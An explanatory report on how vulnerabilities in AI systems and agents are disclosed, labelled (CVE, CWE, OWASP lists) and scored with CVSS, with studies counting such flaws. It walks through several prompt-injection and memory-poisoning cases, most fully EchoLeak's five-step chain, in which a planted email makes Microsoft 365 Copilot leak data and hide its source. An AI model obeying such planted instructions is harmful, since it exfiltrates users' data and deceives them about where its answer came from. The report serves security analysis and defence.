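# Public disclosure of security vulnerabilities in AI systems and AI agents

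## How does a flaw in an AI system become public?

Public disclosure of a security vulnerability means telling everyone, not just the product's maker, about a weakness an attacker could use. AI products have inherited disclosure customs that ordinary software has had for decades. A researcher reports a problem privately, the vendor repairs it, and a notice appears with a unique identifier that others can look up. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a voluntary international effort, provides the identifiers. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker can read something secret, change something without permission, or stop the product from working.

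This definition doesn't cover some failures of AI products well. For example, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine has a defect worth reporting, even though nobody attacked it. The broader term "flaw" covers both vulnerabilities and safety failures that can happen without an attacker.

### The life of a report

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, describes an attack on a personal assistant in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. The assistant is built on a large language model (LLM) and has access to someone's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. The plug-in that connects it to the mailbox can also send mail. An attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant reads the email, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards what it finds to the attacker.

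An outside researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system may tell nobody, publish at once, or follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. If the vendor's own staff find the flaw, they may simply repair the product, and the public may never hear of it.

The researcher needs somewhere to send the report. Many vendors publish a disclosure policy, which says what outsiders may test and report, how to report it, and what legal protection they get. Others list only an email address, or take reports through a commercial platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 AI vendors it examined, or 36%. The sample came from the product lists of the market analyst Gartner, so it leans towards companies that sell to businesses,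 and very small projects may well be less likely to have a channel. A researcher who finds no channel can try the general support desk, give up, or go public.

The next step is triage, in which someone at the vendor, or a platform employee working for the vendor, decides whether the report describes a new problem, whether the policy covers it, and whether it is a security problem at all. Many reports go no further because they duplicate an earlier one or are too vague to act on. Reports on AI products are harder to triage because vendors disagree about which kinds of AI misbehaviour count as security problems. Even serious reports can go unaddressed. Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language-processing models that a single invisible character in the input could disrupt the models. The researchers got little response, and most of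 the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

If the report passes triage, the vendor's engineers try to reproduce the attack. In ordinary software, following the same steps usually produces the same result. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the malicious email might work on three tries out of ten, or stop working after the vendor switches to a newer model. The engineers are more likely to reproduce the attack if the researcher records the model version, the settings and the success rate. If they can't reproduce it, they can close the report, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the flaw is gone or just didn't appear during testing.

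The vendor then rates the severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This formula produces a score from 0 to 10 based on questions such as whether the attacker can work remotely, whether the victim must click on something and how much data leaks. The score affects how soon engineers look at the problem and, if the vendor pays a reward, how much the researcher gets. Piao and colleagues review earlier studies of bug hunters, which repeatedly found complaints about slow replies, disputes over severity and little feedback. With the mailbox assistant, both sides could dispute the severity in good faith, since the researcher could point to the stolen mail and the vendor to the seven out of ten tries that failed. Vendors rarely reject a report just because of a low rating, but they can leave it waiting for months.

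Some disclosure programmes, called bug bounties, pay for valid reports. Others pay nothing but may offer public thanks and some protection from legal action. The vendor sets the payments and decides what qualifies, and both vary widely between AI companies. A vendor can pay for a report without making the flaw public, and researchers can publish findings that earned them nothing.

The vendor also decides whether and how to repair the flaw. OWASP lists three repairs for the mailbox assistant: using a plug-in that can only read mail, logging in to the mailbox with read-only rights, or making the user review each message and press "send". All three limit what a fooled model can do, but they don't make the model harder to fool. A vendor might instead train the model to resist such emails or filter out the wording in the report, but a different wording may still get through. Some vendors accept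 the risk and change nothing.

Once a vulnerability is confirmed, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the vendor itself, can assign it a CVE identifier. The CVE Program gives the authority closest to the product the first chance to decide whether to assign one. Many confirmed flaws never receive an identifier. If the authority does assign one, it also writes the CVE record, a short public entry for that one vulnerability. The rules require another public page about the vulnerability to exist before the record appears or at the same time.

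That other page is usually a security advisory, a notice in which the vendor or project lists the affected versions and the fix. The vendor decides what the advisory says. In a coordinated disclosure, the vendor and the researcher agree on its publication date, and the researcher often publishes a longer, more candid account the same day. Advisories for open-source software often appear on GitHub, where most such projects keep their code.

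The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then copies CVE records and adds scores and labels. GitHub also runs its own advisory database. Companies use scanners that compare their installed software with these databases and raise an alarm when a name and version match. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Segal and colleagues showing that GitHub's review process can delay information that users need. If the mailbox assistant runs only on the vendor's servers, the customer has no installed version to check, so the scanner raises no alarm.

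The CVE Program does not impose any particular disclosure policy, and a researcher whose report has stalled can still write a paper, give a conference talk or contact a journalist, subject to any terms they accepted from the vendor. A flaw can therefore become widely known without having a CVE record.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A plain chatbot produces text. An attacker who controls one can make it give false information, insult people or reveal what is in the conversation, but little else happens unless a person acts on the text. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database query, a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) or an email sender. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, describes how chatbots developed into agents in slides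 for the US standards institute NIST. Consumer chatbots came first, followed by company chatbots that could look things up in company data, then single agents that plan several steps, keep a memory and use tools, and finally groups of agents that divide the work.

Each component added to an AI system gives attackers another target. With tools, a model can take a wrong action instead of only giving a wrong answer. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, so a developer can add a tool in minutes, even one written by a stranger.

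An agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. An agent usually acts under its own account or access key, which may have more rights than the person giving it instructions. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) applies an old computer security term, the "confused deputy", to an agent that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. For example, someone with no access to a company's database could get an agent to run a query there. Limits on individual tools do not always help, because an agent can chain tools. It might fetch confidential data with one permitted call and then put it in an answer that anyone can read.

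An attack can persist after the conversation in which it began if the agent has memory, and it can spread through other agents. In an example of such spread from OWASP, one agent mistakes a suspicious payment for a legitimate one, and downstream agents act on that mistake.

### Five terms, and the difference between a way in and an effect

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV in white letters, invisible to a human reader, that tells the recruiter's AI assistant to rank this candidate first. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instructions are in content that the model reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model.

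A jailbreak is user input that makes a model break its own content rules. For example, a user who has been refused instructions for picking a lock might ask for a story in which a burglar teaches an apprentice to do it. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and an early edition of OWASP's *LLM01*, its entry on prompt injection, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for the direct kind. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques that can be used to support each other, which is now the more useful reading. A job applicant who uses prompt injection on a recruiter's AI assistant is working against the recruiter, while the user who wants the burglar's story is working against the vendor's rules, and there may be no other victim. In older reports, "jailbreak" can mean either technique.

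Tool misuse is when an agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way that its owner did not intend. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's customer-service agent, which is allowed to issue refunds, to refund an order that never existed. The refund passes every permission check without anyone breaking into the payment system. Definitions differ on whether tool misuse requires an attacker. OWASP describes attackers manipulating the agent through deceptive prompts. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, which summarizes OWASP's later list of agent risks, also includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges as causes. Under this broader definition, an agent also misuses a tool if it deletes the wrong folder because its owner's instructions were unclear.

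Excessive agency is OWASP's name for giving a model more permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP traces it to three causes: functions the task does not require, overly broad rights on other systems, and freedom to take serious actions without asking for approval. A household assistant that needs to read the family calendar but can also delete it has excessive agency, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

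Memory poisoning means planting false content in an agent's stored memory so that the agent acts on it later. In an example from OWASP, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent stores it. The agent then books chartered flights as if they were free. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* explains that the planted text keeps affecting the agent in later sessions because the memory persists.

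Some of these terms, such as "prompt injection", describe how an attack got in, and others, such as "tool misuse", describe what it did. Both labels are correct in the mailbox case, because the attacker used prompt injection to make the assistant misuse its power to send mail. A person filing the report may well choose only one of them. If a hundred researchers each report an attack of this sort and write only "prompt injection", a count of the labels will show no tool misuse, even though it happened in all hundred attacks.

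Excessive agency is a condition that the developer built in before any attack, so it is neither a way in nor an effect, but it determines how far an attack can go. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for people who write phone apps, likewise explains that overly broad permissions let someone trick the model into harmful actions. Memory poisoning can be both the effect of one attack and the way in for the next.

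The choice of label reflects a disagreement about what an AI vulnerability is. Piao and colleagues describe one view that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules a model has learned from data, not rules someone wrote as code. People who hold this view have reason to record the mechanism. The other view is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the attacker put it in a database query or a prompt. This second view lets vendors use their existing procedures, but the record may then omit the model's role.

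Software security has long used another kind of label, which names the defect in the code. The standard list of these labels is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Shifat and colleagues show what a CWE label captures and misses with an advisory for spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library. The advisory correctly has the label for code injection, since the package let an attacker's text run as code. But the label doesn't record that the attack came through prompt templates and model-generated content.

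### Lists of risks, techniques and incidents

Four public catalogues come up constantly in discussions of AI flaws, and they record different things.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks broad types of risk in products built on language models. The current edition dates from August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. OWASP (2026) reports that it tested experts' views against thousands of real incidents for this edition. The ranking is still partly a judgement, so a risk can rank high with few recorded incidents, as prompt injection does according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

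*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) serves the same purpose for agents. Its ten risks include tool misuse, memory poisoning and insecure messages between agents, and it gives a real case for most of them. The cases show how easily labels for an attacker's way in mix with labels for an attack's effect. The list files EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, under "agent goal hijack", which is close to a way in, and an incident with Amazon's coding assistant Q under "tool misuse", which is an effect.

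MITRE, the US non-profit that also acts as the CVE Program's secretariat, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. It mostly records the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and it also includes case studies.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which an AI system harmed people or came close to it. Journalists, researchers and ordinary users submit the reports, and editors review each one. Piao and colleagues examined 1,130 incidents from the database, up to December 2024, and found discrimination and misinformation alongside security failures. Many of these incidents involved no attacker.

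The mailbox assistant's flaw would fit under at least two headings in each OWASP list, and ATLAS would cover the technique. The incident database would have an entry only if somebody noticed and reported the theft or near miss. A customer couldn't use any of the four to find out whether their own copy of the assistant was safe, and would have to look for an advisory or a CVE record.

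## What does a public report on an AI flaw contain, and what does it leave out?

Advisories and CVE records have fixed fields that suit ordinary software. Two examples show how much of an AI flaw fits into them. The first is a flaw in spacy-llm, the package in the CWE example above, which developers download and run themselves. The second is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that runs on Microsoft's servers and answers questions using a company's mail, files and chats.

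GCVE's *GHSA-793V-GXFP-9Q9H* (2025) reproduces the GitHub advisory on spacy-llm, and the same public database, GCVE (2025), holds the EchoLeak record. Their main fields are:

| Field | spacy-llm advisory | EchoLeak record |
|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-25362 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Published | 5 March 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| Affected versions | all up to 0.7.2 | a dash |
| Fix | version 0.7.3 | link to Microsoft's advisory |
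| Description | one sentence on template injection | one sentence on "Ai command injection" |
| Weakness type | CWE-1336 and CWE-94 | CWE-74 |
| Severity | "high" | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) |
| Finder | no name | no name |

### The spacy-llm advisory

The advisory works well for developers who use spacy-llm, because a scanner can match the affected versions and a link to the code change lets anyone inspect the fix.

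The flaw in spacy-llm is an old type of software defect found in an AI tool. spacy-llm builds prompts from templates, which are texts with gaps. A template engine fills the gaps, and it can also evaluate small expressions inside the template. If an attacker can write part of the template, the engine may run the attacker's expression as code. CWE-1336 is the specific label for this defect, and CWE-94 is the broader label for code injection.

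It is less clear whether the language model has any part in the attack. Shifat and colleagues describe a route through prompt templates and model-generated content. But the advisory mentions only a malicious "template field", and an engine that runs code while assembling a prompt does so before any model has answered. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model's action from ordinary flaws in AI software. spacy-llm's flaw looks ordinary from the advisory's wording, but the route that Shifat and colleagues describe might place it in the first group. GitHub's form has no field for a model's involvement, and Ma and colleagues needed five researchers to sort their cases by hand, using descriptions, exploits, discussions and patches.

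The advisory also leaves out who can write to the template field. In a private script only the developer can, but in a web service that accepts customers' prompt templates, any customer can. The severity rating assumes the worse case, an attacker who works over the network without an account. The advisory also omits what rights the attacker's code would run with, which determine whether the attacker gets control of one program or the whole machine.

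The security company Hacktive Security published a write-up on 1 April 2025, almost four weeks after the advisory. Its title mentions breaking LLM prompts, but the advisory's description doesn't contain the word "prompt". The advisory now links to the write-up, but a scanner that copies only the advisory's structured fields will omit the write-up's explanation.

Other databases record different details. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-9854* (2025) credits Edoardo Ottavianelli with finding the flaw but lists no fixed version, although GitHub's advisory does. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-25362 (GCVE-0-2025-25362)* (2025) shows that MITRE, which assigned the CVE identifier, left the weakness type as "n/a" in its part of the record. According to the change history in Arawa's *CVE-2025-25362* (2025), the CWE-94 label and a CVSS score of 9.8 were added a day after publication, and NVD has since marked the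 record "Deferred", a status connected with its labelling backlog.

A score of 9.8 normally counts as critical, but GitHub lists the flaw's severity as "high". This is probably because the advisory also has a rating under the newer CVSS 4.0, which takes into account that only a demonstration of the attack exists. Someone who filters for critical flaws could therefore see this one in one database and miss it in another.

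### EchoLeak, in one sentence and in five steps

The EchoLeak record contains even less detail. It describes the flaw only as "Ai command injection" in Copilot that lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. It doesn't mention that the attack begins with an email.

The finders worked at Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, sets out the chain:

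1. The attacker sends the victim an email from outside the company. Its instructions appear to address a human reader, so they get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The email waits until the victim asks Copilot a question on a topic it seems to cover. Copilot then retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. The researchers made this more likely by writing one long email about many common office topics.
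3. The model follows the email's instructions and picks out the most sensitive information it can see.
4. The model writes that information into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside addresses, but it missed an unusual way of writing them.
5. The victim's browser tries to load the image, with no click. The browser accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through one of Microsoft's own services, which passes the stolen data on.

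The email also includes an instruction never to mention the email, so nothing in Copilot's answer shows the victim where the instructions came from.

Copilot could search the victim's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, but not files the victim had no right to open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes a comment that a user's own files may still be sensitive. No permission check failed, because the outsider used an insider's access, as in the confused deputy problem. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

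The record includes none of these steps or permissions, which an administrator would need to decide what to check in other products. The finders' advice on protection is also inconsistent. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's shorter question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can label sensitive data to restrict its use or configure Copilot to ignore external emails. The record has no field for such settings, so it doesn't help an administrator choose between the two accounts.

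Ravia's write-up also has a commercial purpose, since it ends by recommending Aim's own protective software. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that adversaries could weaponize against an LLM application. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) instead called it an extended variant of data theft already seen in a dozen products. Willison also gives the timing, which the record lacks. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out the fix by 11 June.

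One CVE record can cover several findings. EchoLeak has a single record, but Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain and mentions others the team found along the way, and Aim Labs disclosed several chains to Microsoft.

The record does add a tag marking Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service", which explains the dash in place of a version number, since customers had nothing to install. Three days after publication, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an assessment that listed no exploitation and noted that attackers could automate the attack. On 16 November 2026, the database still showed a 7% estimated chance that attackers would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days. That estimate is harder to use, because Microsoft had repaired the only copy of the service more than a year earlier.

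### CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection

The researchers who found EchoLeak describe it as an indirect prompt injection, but its weakness label doesn't mention prompts. Microsoft first labeled it CWE-77 (command injection), and that label still appears in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government copy of the record last modified in August 2025. The original record now has CWE-74, a broader label for any failure to make special characters or commands harmless before another component processes them.

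A closer label, CWE-1427, already existed. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the entry, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, drawing partly on suggestions from 2023. MITRE added it to the CWE list in version 4.16, released on 19 November 2024, about seven months before the EchoLeak record appeared.

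Even so, Microsoft could defend leaving out CWE-1427. The entry's description warns about outside sources, such as web pages that a model retrieves. But under its instructions for choosing a label, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may need a different one if the real mistake was to trust a third-party source at all. EchoLeak fits both passages, so two careful people could label it differently. Copilot mixed an outsider's instructions with its own, which points to CWE-1427, but it also let an outsider's email into the same context as company secrets, which points to a different label.

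Labelling can also be careless. One of the 32 vulnerabilities listed under CWE-1427 in CIRCL's database in early December 2026 concerns an unsafe library call in the IBM i operating system, and its description doesn't mention a language model.

The CWE list covers agents less well than prompts. In April 2026 MITRE grouped the list's AI-related entries under the title *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Only four were specific to AI: poor handling of manipulated inputs such as altered images, unchecked model output, prompt injection (CWE-1427), and badly chosen model settings. None dealt specifically with tools, memory or messages between agents. "Excessive agency" appeared only as another name for CWE-250, a general entry for software that runs with more rights than it needs. That entry covers an assistant with too many permissions, but it less clearly covers one that has the right permissions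 and uses them without asking.

Version 5.0 of the list, from October 2026, may help there. It has a rewritten entry, CWE-356, which MITRE now calls "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action". The name would suit an agent that deletes files without asking for approval. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) also announces 16 new weaknesses and a way to record the phases of AI development in which a weakness arises. The April list has no agent-specific entry, but version 5.0 might, since the announcement discusses only one new weakness at length, and that one concerns hardware simulation.

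MITRE says progress is slow because most AI research describes attacks, while CWE describes the underlying mistakes. Tool misuse is an effect, and it might come from excessive rights, a missing approval step or text that the developer should not have trusted. A new CWE entry called "tool misuse" would again confuse how an attacker gets in with the effect of the attack.

### How EchoLeak scored 9.3

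CVSS version 3.1 turns eight choices into a number. Microsoft and NVD agreed on six of them for EchoLeak and disagreed on two.

| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | network (0.85) | network (0.85) |
| How complex is the attack? | low (0.77) | low (0.77) |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | none (0.85) | none (0.85) |
| Must another person take part? | no (0.85) | no (0.85) |
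| Does the harm reach beyond the flawed component's authority? ("scope") | yes | no |
| Loss of confidentiality | high (0.56) | high (0.56) |
| Loss of integrity | low (0.22) | none (0) |
| Loss of availability | none (0) | none (0) |

The first four weights give the exploitability score, which measures how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three give the harm. The formula first combines them, so that two kinds of loss count for more than one but for less than their sum:

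1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because Microsoft chose a changed scope, the impact score is:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

A changed scope also multiplies the total by 1.08:

1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.293

CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3, or "critical". The sub-scores of 3.9 and 4.7 in the record match.

With NVD's choices, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5, or "high". Either disagreement alone would change the score. An unchanged scope with a low loss of integrity would give 8.2, and a changed scope with no loss of integrity would give 8.6.

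Neither disagreement has an obvious answer. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes Copilot as violating its trust boundary, which supports Microsoft's view that the harm spread beyond the flawed component. NVD's choice makes sense if Copilot and the data it may read count as one system. On integrity, the attack changed no stored file, but it made Copilot hide a source from the user. Aim Security went further than both Microsoft and NVD, describing a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", although its researchers demonstrated a leak. A later Copilot flaw, described in STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025), has the same basic ratings as NVD gave EchoLeak and the same score of 7.5, but Microsoft labelled its severity "critical".

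### Did the victim take part?

Both scorers rated EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, which is also debatable. Changing that rating to "required" lowers its value in the formula from 0.85 to 0.62 and reduces exploitability to 2.835. Microsoft's score then becomes 1.08 × (2.835 + 4.717) = 8.156, which rounds up to 8.2 and makes the flaw "high" instead of "critical".

User interaction could be rated "none" because the victim never opens the email, clicks a link or approves anything. Ravia stresses that the attack relies on no specific behaviour, so a company could not train its staff to avoid it. The rating could also be "required", because no data leaves until the victim asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email.

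"None" is clearly right for an agent that reads every incoming email on a schedule, because nobody needs to be at the keyboard. EchoLeak falls between that case and an ordinary malicious attachment.

CVSS 4.0 has a middle level of user interaction, "passive", for victims who only use a product normally. It fits EchoLeak better than "none" or "required", the two options in version 3.1. But vendors still publish 3.1 scores, and they differ in which option they choose. In November 2026 Amazon published a record, reproduced by CIRCL, of a flaw in its coding agent Kiro Web. Malicious content could run commands in a customer's development environment when the agent repeated it to the user. Amazon rated user interaction as "required", which gave the flaw a score of 8.8. Rating it "none" would have raised the score to 9.8.

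### What the formula has no place for

CVSS 3.1 has no entry for how often an attack works. EchoLeak depended on Copilot retrieving the right email and on the model following its instructions. A scorer could treat this uncertainty as high attack complexity, which would lower Microsoft's score of 9.3 to 7.5. But attack complexity has only two levels, so an attack that works nine times in ten could get the same score as one that works once in a thousand. Research can lose this information too. When Ma and colleagues built tests for their collection of flaws, they replayed fixed attack texts to avoid the variation in model output.

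A description can include some of the details that the score omits. Amazon's Kiro Web record lists five examples of models the attack may work with, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Because the names are in free text, a database can't easily sort records by them.

The harm from an agent flaw also depends on which tools a deployer has connected. Suppose a flaw in a popular agent framework lets outsiders steer the model. At a company that has connected only a public weather service, an attacker can at most falsify a forecast, which gives the flaw a CVSS score of 5.3 out of 10. At a company that has connected its payroll database with full rights, the same flaw scores 9.8. Each company can recalculate the score for its own circumstances, but the public record normally has one base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case, and the framework's developers may not know what that worst case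 is.

OWASP has proposed a scoring system for agents, AIVSS, to handle such differences. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reports that the first draft took account of autonomy, tool use, unpredictable behaviour and changing agent identities. Huang (2026) announced a fuller version on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds factors that raise it. An agent that issues refunds on its own would therefore score higher than one with the same flaw that waits for a clerk's approval.

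This makes AIVSS more useful to a company assessing its own agent than to a vendor filling in a public record. The vendor of an agent framework would have to base the score on a guess about how much autonomy and which tools its customers have chosen. Unpredictability is also hard to score, because it makes an agent harder to test and control but can also make an attack fail. If a scorer counts it only as an aggravating factor, an unreliable attack could score higher than a reliable one. OWASP also says the AIVSS list of core risks will need updating, so a score from 2026 may not be comparable with one from a later version.

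## Which kinds of attack are reported most?

The most reported kind of attack depends on the source. CVE records cover vulnerabilities that somebody decided to publish, and among those for AI products, ordinary software defects are the most common. Many of these defects are in the drivers for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. The bounty platform HackerOne counts the reports its customers accepted, whether or not they became public, and prompt injection was its fastest-growing kind of AI report in 2025. Security companies that filter their customers' traffic count attempted attacks.

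### AI flaws among CVE records

The largest count comes from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, filtered a database of 330,239 CVE records by keyword and then had a language model check the matches. They found 6,086 AI-related vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025 and sorted them into eight groups:

| Group | Records, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
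|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | up 21.6% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | up 52.2% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | from 419 to 756 |
| AI model security | 876 | 14.4% | up 76.1% |
| AI data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | down 11.4% |
| Agentic AI | 363 | 6.0% | from 74 to 263 |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% | from 26 to 52 |
| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% | from 0 to 95 |

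The GPU group covers Nvidia's drivers, software libraries and AI computers. Most of the flaws in it are memory errors that let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control. Many of the drivers are also used for video games, so it is debatable whether a flaw in one of them is an AI vulnerability.

Agents account for only 6.0% of the records over the eight years, but their share of AI records rose from 4.7% (74 of 1,583) in 2024 to 12.3% (263 of 2,130) in 2025.

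In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposed a category and another criticised the choice. Maugeri found that about 2,000 of the records, or 1.57%, were relevant to AI. That is less than half the share in Girnus and colleagues' yearly figures, which come to 3.3% for the same five years.

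Hardware may explain much of the difference. Without the GPU group, Girnus and colleagues' total falls to 2,959, or 1.3% of all CVE records from 2018 to 2025. The comparison is rough because Maugeri's years and categories are different, but it suggests that including graphics drivers could double the apparent size of the problem.

Maugeri also divided the 1.57% of records that were AI-relevant into two groups. Ordinary vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on made up 1.05 percentage points. Attacks on the AI itself, such as prompt injection or manipulated inputs, made up the other 0.52, or about one AI-relevant record in three. Maugeri adds that some kinds of attack on AI that NIST lists hardly appear in CVE records, and asks for more detailed write-ups.

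Only 664 of Girnus and colleagues' 6,086 records have a CWE label, which identifies the type of defect. The most common type is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, with 62 records. It is followed by code injection with 45, unsafe deserialization (loading a saved file in a way that runs code hidden inside it) with 38, and operating-system command injection with 35. Among MCP servers, injection flaws account for more than 60%.

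These 664 labelled records are unlikely to be a fair sample of the full collection. Half of the collection concerns hardware, where memory errors dominate. Yet integer overflow is the only defect in the top ten that is typical of such low-level code, and it ranks tenth, with 19 records. The labelled records probably lean towards web applications and open-source tools.

Reading every record by hand avoids this problem but limits the size of the collection. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, did this for 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects that developers use to build LLM products. They judged 81.5% to be traditional flaws, such as missing access checks. Of the 98 they judged specific to language models, 54 came from careless handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets. Another 24, or 4.5% of all 529, came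 from software that used a model's output without adequate checks. These include prompt injections that let an attacker run code or query a database.

### Flaws that need a language model

Wang and colleagues count a malicious model file as a flaw specific to language models. Ma and colleagues don't, because they count only flaws that an attacker exploits through the model's action, and this attack succeeds while the file is loading.

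Very few records pass this stricter test. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found 41 (1.4%) that an attacker can exploit only by involving a model. They found another 75 in LLM software that an attacker can exploit without the model. When they applied the same test to an earlier collection of 1,229 vulnerabilities, 11 passed.

In 20 of the 41 cases, the model writes code or a formula that the surrounding software then runs. For example, an attacker could get the document-chat agent in Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, to write a malicious expression into a query plan. A data-analysis library would then evaluate it, which could give the attacker control of the host machine. In seven cases the model writes a harmful database query, and in another seven an agent picks a tool or fills in its arguments in a way that serves the attacker.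 In the remaining seven, software displays or interprets the model's output unsafely. Ma and colleagues left out cases with too little evidence, so 41 is probably an undercount.

Shifat and colleagues got a far higher share for prompt injection. They collected 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026, set aside those for packages unrelated to language models, and drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260. Two of them then labelled each advisory with one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list:

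| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up costs or exhausting a machine) | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

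With a sample of this size, each of the larger figures could be off by six to eight points. Supply chain is clearly first, but the order of excessive agency and prompt injection could easily be reversed. The supply chain figure is high partly because the researchers looked at GitHub advisories. OWASP's category covers weaknesses in the models, tools and packages that other people build on, and most GitHub advisories are about such packages.

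Two choices explain most of the gap between 18% and 1.4%. Shifat and colleagues started with advisories that mention language-model terms, while Ma and colleagues started with every record for each component, including many ordinary bugs. Ma and colleagues also required proof that the attack needs the model, while Shifat and colleagues asked which risks an advisory illustrates. The second choice matters even without the first. If 18% holds for all 260 advisories, GitHub published about 47 on prompt injection in 13 months, more than the 41 cases Ma and colleagues found in three databases covering three years.

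The two teams agree about the weaknesses in the underlying code. Shifat and colleagues found that code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization were the most common CWE weaknesses, and they found none that was new to language models.

Bounty reports on open-source software look much the same. For *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 reports from huntr, a platform that pays for flaws in open-source AI software. The total includes reports on other software from before huntr began to specialise in AI in 2023. Among the AI vulnerabilities, the most common type was path traversal (11.3%), in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the folder it should stay in. The next most common were improper access control (7.6%), denial of service (5.9%), command injection (5.5%)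 and stored cross-site scripting (4.2%).

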